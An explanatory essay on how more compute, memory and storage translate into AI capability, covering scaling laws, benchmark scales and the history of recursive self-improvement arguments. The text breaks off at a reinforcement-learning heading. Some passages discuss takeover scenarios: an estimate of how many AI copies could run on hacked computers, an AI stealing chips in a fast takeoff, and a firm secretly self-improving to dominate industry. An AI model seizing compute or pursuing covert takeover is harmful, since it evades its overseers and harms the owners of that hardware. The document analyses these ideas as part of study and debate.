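# How much an AI gains from more compute and storage: scaling, self-improvement and limits on hardware

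## What do compute, storage and headroom mean for a self-improving AI?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The speed of this process depends partly on ideas and partly on hardware. Developers can use extra hardware to increase capability in several ways. They can train a system or its successor on more chips, let the finished system work longer on a problem or run many copies of it, give it more memory for text, data and past work, and test more ideas for the next system. The same amount of extra hardware adds far more capability in some of these uses than in others. These differences also matter for policy, because hardware is the input that governments can count.

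### The hardware

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A computer combines these with an input by multiplication and addition to produce an output. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or by the number of chips and the hours they run. Most of the calculation runs on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A processing node is one server, often with eight accelerators alongside ordinary processors, memory and a fast network link. A data centre connects thousands of nodes, and a large training run uses many of them at once.

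Four properties of a node matter here, and more of one usually can't make up for a lack of another. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations per second. Memory capacity is how much data the chips can hold for immediate use. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between that memory and the arithmetic units. Long-term storage, on flash drives or disks, is much larger and slower than memory, and keeps its contents when the power is off. Laboratories use it for training data, saved copies of models and records of past work.

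Arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth limit an AI in different ways. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations per second, holds 80 gigabytes in memory and moves a little over 3 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs two such chips. To write one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chips must read every parameter once, which takes about 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, about two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Doubling the chips' bandwidth would therefore nearly halve the user's wait, while doubling their arithmetic speed would barely shorten it. Operators get around much of this limit by serving many users together, because each read of the parameters then serves all of them, but every extra conversation takes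 up more memory. A total in FLOP is therefore a good measure of a training run but a rather poor guide to what a machine can do with a finished model.

### What a laboratory does with its chips

An AI laboratory uses compute for training, inference and experiments. Training compute produces a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Inference compute runs a trained model for customers or the laboratory's own staff. Experiment compute supports trial runs that test research ideas and do not produce a released model.

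Final training runs may use less of an AI company's research compute than experiments do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. How a company divides its research compute also changes over time. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share going to coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share is not public, so the current share could still be modest.

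### What self-improvement looks like now

In current practice, a "self-improving AI" is a model that helps a laboratory's staff build the next model. It writes experiment code, launches and watches training runs, and looks for faster ways to do the calculations. This differs from a program rewriting its own source code, which the phrase suggests. A model's abilities are stored in billions of parameters set by training, and neither engineers nor the model can edit those by hand as they would edit a program.

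According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's main finding was that humans remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from people using AI as a research assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the assessment.

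Whether any of it counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. OpenAI uses the term for AI accelerating the development of future AI, which is clearly happening. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human help, which no laboratory has reported. Cunningham and colleagues object that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology in human history. They instead use the concept of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in hardware or human labour.

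How much hardware a self-improving AI needs depends on how it improves. A program that rewrote its own code might get better on the machine it already had, whereas a laboratory that builds successors needs compute for experiments and a new training run in each round. Some improvements don't require training, such as better serving code that makes an existing model cheaper to run the same day, but the big steps have come from training.

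### Headroom, and what it buys

Headroom is the amount of hardware a system could use divided by the amount it uses now. A system that runs on 1,000 chips and could get 32,000 has a headroom of 32. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the system gains from additional hardware.

Suppose capability grows as compute raised to some power *a*. Multiplying compute by a headroom *h* then multiplies capability by *h*^*a*, so a capability gain of *g* requires a headroom of *g*^(1/*a*). When *a* = 1, doubling compute doubles capability. When *a* is below 1, returns diminish, and the required headroom grows rapidly as *a* shrinks.

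| Exponent *a* | Headroom to double capability | Headroom to multiply it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

The doubling figures for the three lower exponents appear in a guest post on the Noahpinion blog by the futurist Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of rapid self-improvement. He ranks the possible returns from accelerating ones down to a flat ceiling. Logarithmic returns, where multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount, rank below power laws with a small exponent. If every tenfold increase adds five points to a score, gaining twenty points needs a headroom of 10,000. Doubling a score from 50 to 100 needs 10^10, and doubling it again to 200 needs 10^20. The factor needed for each doubling therefore rises steeply, whereas under a power law it stays the same.

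Returns are weaker still when each tenfold increase in hardware adds less than the one before. If the first increase adds five points and each later one adds four fifths as much as the previous one, the total gain approaches 25 points but never exceeds it, however much hardware is added.

Economists describe all these cases with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For a power law the elasticity is the exponent, so at *a* = 0.2, one percent more compute gives about 0.2% more capability. In the logarithmic example the elasticity falls as the score rises, from about 0.04 at a score of 50 to about 0.02 at 100. An elasticity measured today is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase unless there is some reason to think it stays constant. Elasticities also multiply along a chain of causes. Cunningham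 and colleagues use this to derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration from two effects, that better software makes better models and that better models find better software.

Better software lets the same chips do more, which complicates measuring compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues say that the training compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure efficiency rose 700-fold. (Some writers define the term as the compute needed, so that progress makes it fall.) Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that quadruples its chips and triples its efficiency has twelve times the effective compute.

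*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies three yearly trends: 1.5 times more compute per dollar, 2.5 times more spending and 3 times better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down. At that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1,024 in about three years, but most of the growth comes from spending and software, and neither trend is guaranteed to continue.

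The multiplication also implicitly assumes that a software improvement is worth the same factor at every model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of pretraining progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If these are right, effective compute is a convenient approximation, and a laboratory that tests ideas on small models will misjudge their value on large ones.

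### Two yardsticks, and why neither measures capability as such

All of this treats capability as a quantity that can double. In practice, researchers have test scores, which they summarize in two standard ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one number. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all these values together, then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

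The same ten-point gain on this scale can mean a larger improvement on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that goes from 140 to 150 should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A model's score also depends on which tests are used, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the same model separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a third party's page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

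METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons were roughly five times shorter when the required success rate was 80%. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

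People often misread an AI's time horizon as the time it can work unattended. It measures the amount of human labour replaced, which the AI usually gets through much faster, as one of the measure's main developers explains in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026). According to the same list, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and the error bars for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, run from under two hours to over twenty. Estimates of how fast horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in those times shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

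There is also a gap between test tasks and real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do inside a laboratory. OpenAI's figures lend this a little support. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours in October 2026 implies a horizon of perhaps three hours, whereas METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in January. The error bars on METR's figure include three hours, and the two sets of tasks differ in kind, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the three-hour figure is probably more relevant to what more compute does for AI research.

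Even with perfect data, capability would lack a good scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that "twice as capable" requires a scale with a true zero, and "improving faster" requires at least equal intervals, like those between degrees of temperature. The ECI has no true zero: GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed its convention. Its intervals depend on the assumed shape of the curve that links benchmark scores to capability. Benchmark makers also design tests to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

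The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate is informative, but it depends on the assumption that a one-point gain now represents as much improvement as a one-point gain did earlier.

The choice of scale can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones without any change in the models. ECI scores have risen roughly in step with the logarithm of training compute, which implies diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the ECI, and the same data then give an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling compute multiplies this measure of capability by about 90. They note that the elasticity depends on the choice of scale, but their condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not, because the choice cancels out along the feedback loop.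 The time horizon is also sensitive to scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats it as roughly an exponential of a test score, and observes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

A claim of a "large gain" therefore needs a stated measure, such as ECI points, doublings of the time horizon, or a particular job done at a particular success rate. Another essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, favours tracking milestones and real-world effects over a single number, but acknowledges that the effects lag and are harder to measure. For self-improvement, a natural milestone is the share of a laboratory's own research tasks that its models finish unaided. That share can't exceed 100%, though, and laboratories that reach it could still get very different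 amounts of progress from each extra chip.

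## Why did early writers expect more hardware to make such an AI much more capable?

The first version of the argument that an AI could build better AIs barely depends on hardware. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that building the first such machine would take a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, and much of the paper sets out a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. Later writers added hardware to the argument, mostly as a way to multiply the software's existing intelligence.

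### Better designers and faster designers

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into explicit premises. The crucial premise is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. But the thesis could fail. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not if returns diminish or some other input runs short.

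Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 and which comes entirely from faster hardware. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that. Chalmers stipulates that faster thinking with no other change doesn't count as more intelligence.

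More hardware can make an AI faster, but whether it also makes the AI think better depends on how developers built it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if developers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain accuracy, extra computing power only gives the same mind running faster or in more copies. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or extend the learning, and extending the learning mostly requires more compute. Even so, Chalmers considered software the biggest bottleneck and declined to forecast AI from hardware trends.

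Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings of 2001 and 2008 popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", had a similar view of what he called seed AI, a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. In a mailing-list message about IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer, Yudkowsky (1999) supposed that any half-decent seed AI could adapt itself to the machine, even without human-level intelligence. He worried more that developers might need such hardware to get a seed AI working at all, so on this view hardware matters most at the start.

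### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

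More hardware provides the first two forms fairly directly. Bostrom notes that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, and a computer can keep growing because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Quality is harder to get from hardware. Bostrom argues that any of the forms could eventually lead to the others, since a fast or numerous workforce could do the research that produces a better design. That is plausible, but it means the effect of hardware on quality depends on how hard the research is.

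Faster processing is not interchangeable with more processors either. In the reading guide's example, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact online ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. With *f* = 0.95, a thousand processors give a speed-up of 19.6, and adding more can never raise it above 20. Sotala adds that extra processors often let a program take on a bigger problem in the same time. For a mind, that could mean following more trains of thought at once or weighing more considerations in a decision.

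Sotala also estimated how many copies of itself an AI could run on stolen computers. In 2012 the volunteer computing project Folding@home got about 10^15 operations per second from 290,000 home machines, or 3.4 billion each. Sotala assumed a hacked network of 350,000 machines, each a hundred times faster than those, and an AI that needs 10^13 operations per second. Such a network could run about 12,000 copies. This number depends heavily on how much computation the AI needs. Sotala cites estimates for a purpose-built AI that include 10^11 and 10^14 operations per second, which would give about 1.2 million copies or 1,200. For a full emulation of a human brain he cites at least 10^18, which is more than the whole network could supply.

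### One-off gains and reinvested gains

Adding hardware once makes an AI's workforce larger or faster once. Its capability keeps growing only if the extra output also raises later output. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the difference with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond. The bond pays $500 a year, which he spends. After fifty years he has earned $5,025,000 instead of $5,000,000, a gain of half a percent, and the percentage will be the same after a hundred years.

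Now suppose he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. His holdings grow by 4% a year, to about $148,000 after ten years, $711,000 after fifty and $5.05 million after a hundred. By year fifty the bonds pay about $35,500 a year, compared with $5,000 if he had spent all the interest.

Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimizes its own code. The compiler gets faster once, and optimizing itself again brings no further gain. Buying chips also gives a one-time gain, unless the AI uses them to get more chips or find better software.

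To test whether a feedback loop is strong, Yudkowsky suggested giving the system a one-time boost and seeing how much faster it then grows. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers ten years older or newer would change the eighteen-month doubling time by only about a month, which would mean that better computers do little to speed up chip design. A commenter objected that designing modern processors takes simulations too heavy for old machines. Yudkowsky replied that clusters of old machines could probably manage, but neither had figures from Intel. If the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and not very interesting, because the minds in it get faster but not smarter.

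### The rate-of-improvement equation

Bostrom gives the general form of the problem as an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort brings only a small gain. Intelligence (*I*) grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, and its growth over time depends on how *O* and *R* change as *I* rises. In the illustrative cases below, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

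| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Intelligence after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 1.9 |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to *I*² | 1.7 |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to *I* | 1.9 |
| Proportional to *I* | Constant | 2.5 |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to 1/*I* | 10, and infinite at year ten |

In the second and third cases, the AI contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence. It still improves no faster than it would if a fixed team of outside researchers were working against constant recalcitrance, so feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion.

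Hardware can affect both optimisation power and recalcitrance. More chips mean more or faster copies of the AI, which raises optimisation power. If spare chips are available and the system becomes smarter just by running on them, recalcitrance is low. Sotala, among others, calls such a reserve a hardware overhang. Once the spare chips run out, the AI has to wait for new factories or find better algorithms, and recalcitrance rises.

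Bostrom meant his equations only as illustrations. One of his examples reaches infinity after eighteen months, and *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his caveat that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of computing, "if not sooner". Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* raised a more damaging objection. If hardware is cheap and helpful, they argued, developers will already have bought plenty of it before their AI reaches human level. Spare hardware also gives only a one-off gain. The case for a fast takeoff therefore rests on a huge rise in optimisation power, and one commenter found the chapter's argument for that too qualitative. The claim that developers would buy hardware early has held up rather well, given how fast spending on compute has grown.

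*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the strongest case that extra hardware could trigger runaway self-improvement. It compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Adding uranium raises *k* because each neutron then has more atoms to hit. A lot of extra hardware might likewise push a self-improving AI from below 1 to above it, because every software improvement is worth more on a larger machine. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company.

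Yudkowsky saw almost no way to estimate how likely this is. He also gives the opposing argument that most computing problems have logarithmic returns, in which case the process fizzles out. He expected more from algorithms than from hardware, and thought it pointless to predict AI by plotting chip trends. There was some evidence for this view. On one production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites, performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, roughly 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI uses chips it already has or can quickly rent or steal, rather than waiting for someone to build a factory.

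### The evidence from brains

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' (Yudkowsky says around four), and humans have been to the Moon. This doesn't show that tripling an AI's hardware would make it enormously more capable, because human and chimpanzee brains also differ in organization. Yudkowsky argues that if enlargement alone had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has shown that neuron counts differ across primates too, but brain organization changed along with them. Language also lets humans build on the work of millions of others, so the Moon landing can't be explained by the abilities of a single brain alone.

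The comparison does support two weaker conclusions. First, the step to human intelligence, which also involved better algorithms, didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware. This counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing. Second, Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, because brains grew. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking had little value, evolution would have favored the lower energy use and brains would have shrunk. He admits that this is almost no evidence of how much a larger brain gains when the algorithms stay the same.

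Comparisons among people come closer to holding brain design fixed. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, and studies by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) and Nave and colleagues (2019) also found a weak relationship. At 0.3, brain size accounts for 9% of the variation in scores, and a brain one standard deviation larger than average predicts an IQ about 4.5 points higher. Part of the correlation may arise because childhood nutrition or disease affects both brain size and IQ. Sotala takes such correlations, in rats and across species as well as in people, to suggest that more parallel computing power could make a mind generally more intelligent, but they support this only weakly. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger than average is within the normal human range, and it clearly doesn't produce superintelligence. That range is too narrow to show what a thousandfold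 increase would do.

The analogy also fits only some uses of hardware. A person with a larger brain has the extra neurons from childhood and learns with them. The closest equivalent is training a bigger model from the start, so brain size is weak evidence of how much a finished model gains from more chips.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, in blog posts later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and he asked what it would take to convince an investor. He argued that tools have always helped improve other tools, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth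 rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people developing them. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But by Hanson's account, the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped it much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

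Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped the team a little, but not enough to produce the next round of tools much faster, and the team's own brains stayed the same. An AI, he argued, could use its gains to improve the thing that does the thinking. Hanson answered that many loops in which each factor helps the next never accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out what even simple growth models usually include. Yudkowsky granted that a loop with weak returns can grow more slowly than the process it started from, and said that most AIs wouldn't take off.

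Hanson agreed that hardware was powerful. In his 1998 model, as Yudkowsky describes it, anyone can turn computers into workers by running emulated human brains on them, and the world economy comes to double within months. The two men disagreed about where the gains would go. Yudkowsky thought one project could gain a large lead using only existing chips. Hanson expected growth to spread through the whole economy, including chip factories, so it would start more slowly but wouldn't be capped by the existing stock of chips. Today's laboratories resemble Hanson's picture in that they depend on outside suppliers for their chips. But when one of them trains a better model, it can put thousands of copies to work on research almost at once, which Engelbart could not do with his engineers.

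## How much more capable does a model become when more compute is spent on training it?

Bostrom, Good and Yudkowsky had to guess what a mind would gain from more hardware. For language models, researchers can measure the gain by training the same design at many sizes and comparing the results. Extra compute makes a model slightly better at predicting text, by a fairly well-known amount. How much more the model can then do is less certain. Rough estimates suggest that ten times the training compute makes its time horizon four to eight times longer.

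### How researchers fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. The usual measure of performance is the loss, an average prediction error. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6.

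To fit the law, researchers train many models the same way but with different numbers of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*), and record each model's final loss. A run takes about 6*ND* operations, because for each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The researchers then choose a formula, tune its constants until it matches the recorded losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger run.

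In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changed with compute, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When compute was used optimally, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced loss by about 11%. Increasing only the model size or only the dataset gave diminishing returns. The researchers recommended using most of any extra compute to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, they would use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text.

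Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They gave two main reasons why Kaplan's team had reached a different result: it had used the same schedule for shrinking the adjustments to parameters in every run, whatever the run's length, and most of its models were very small. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, but made it a quarter of the size and used over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

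Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Some of the compute in these training runs therefore goes toward reducing running costs rather than increasing capability.

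### A worked tenfold increase

Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same study's other methods gave about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected formula is:

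*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

The table applies it to Chinchilla and to three successive tenfold increases in compute. With each increase, parameters and text both grow by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
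| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 2.7%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. But the avoidable part of the loss, the part above *E*, falls by a third, and by about a third again with each further tenfold increase.

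The later rows are less certain. The estimate of *E* has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the 0.046 left in the last row. The formula may also be wrong far outside the data. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula's error on distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's, though in another the two were about equally accurate.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

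Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't test any particular skill. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 50%. The model has gone from almost always wrong to right half the time, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.039, less than the 0.053 in the first step of the table.

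Small improvements in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If a task takes a hundred steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61%.

Neither example shows which skills a model will gain when its loss falls by a given amount. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure most of what later training adds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, loss curves that Anthropic released in December 2026 show successive models with almost the same pretraining loss but clearly different capability scores.

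### Board games as a clean case

Board games avoid some of these problems because playing strength is easy to measure. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks learned entirely by playing against themselves, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Jones rated the networks on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player has ten-to-one odds of winning. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker version. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Strength rose smoothly, with no sudden jumps.

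Adding one row and one column to the game board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from a 3×3 to a 9×9 board multiplied it by about 118,000. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes show how much compute a harder problem will need.

As with the ECI, whether these returns look diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, but strength measured as the odds of winning grows slightly faster than compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, where Elo rises with the logarithm of compute and playing strength therefore follows a power law.

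Hex is also an unusually favourable case, because the program can generate as many games as needed and the rules determine who won. Most of the work people want from an AI has neither advantage.

### From training compute to broad capability

The ECI is the closest equivalent to Elo for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues' elasticity of 6.5 comes from comparing ECI scores with training compute across many models in Epoch AI's data. It means a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase.

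By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The fifteen points gained from ten times the training compute would then be three doublings, making the horizon about eight times longer, for example eight hours instead of one.

This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical frontier models with a tenfold difference in compute and measured the time horizon of each. The slope comes from models of different ages, and Cunningham and colleagues note that compute data are scarce for models released since 2024. The rule of thumb reflects the models available when the index came out, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

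The slope is probably also too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison across models can attribute algorithmic gains to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the ECI, reduced this problem by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Converted to today's ECI scale, the average slope is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, ranging from about 7 to 11 across the three families.

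Ho and colleagues also fitted a direct link between capability and time horizon, using models that METR had tested. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Combined with the average Llama slope, the fit implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times longer.

| Source of the slope | ECI points per tenfold compute | Growth in time horizon | Compute needed to double the horizon |
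|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 | About 8 times | About 2.2 times |
| Comparison within Llama families (Ho and colleagues) | 9 | About 4 times | About 3 times |

Past progress gives a rough check on these slopes. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in training compute at four to five times a year since 2010. At their slope, that growth alone would add 9 or 10 ECI points a year. But Epoch AI found that the best models gained only 6 points a year before reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and some of that gain came from better algorithms. Either the slope is too steep or the compute behind the leading models was growing more slowly than usual at the time. The Llama slope implies about 6 points a year, which fits better but would mean that better algorithms contributed almost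 nothing.

### Reinforcement learning

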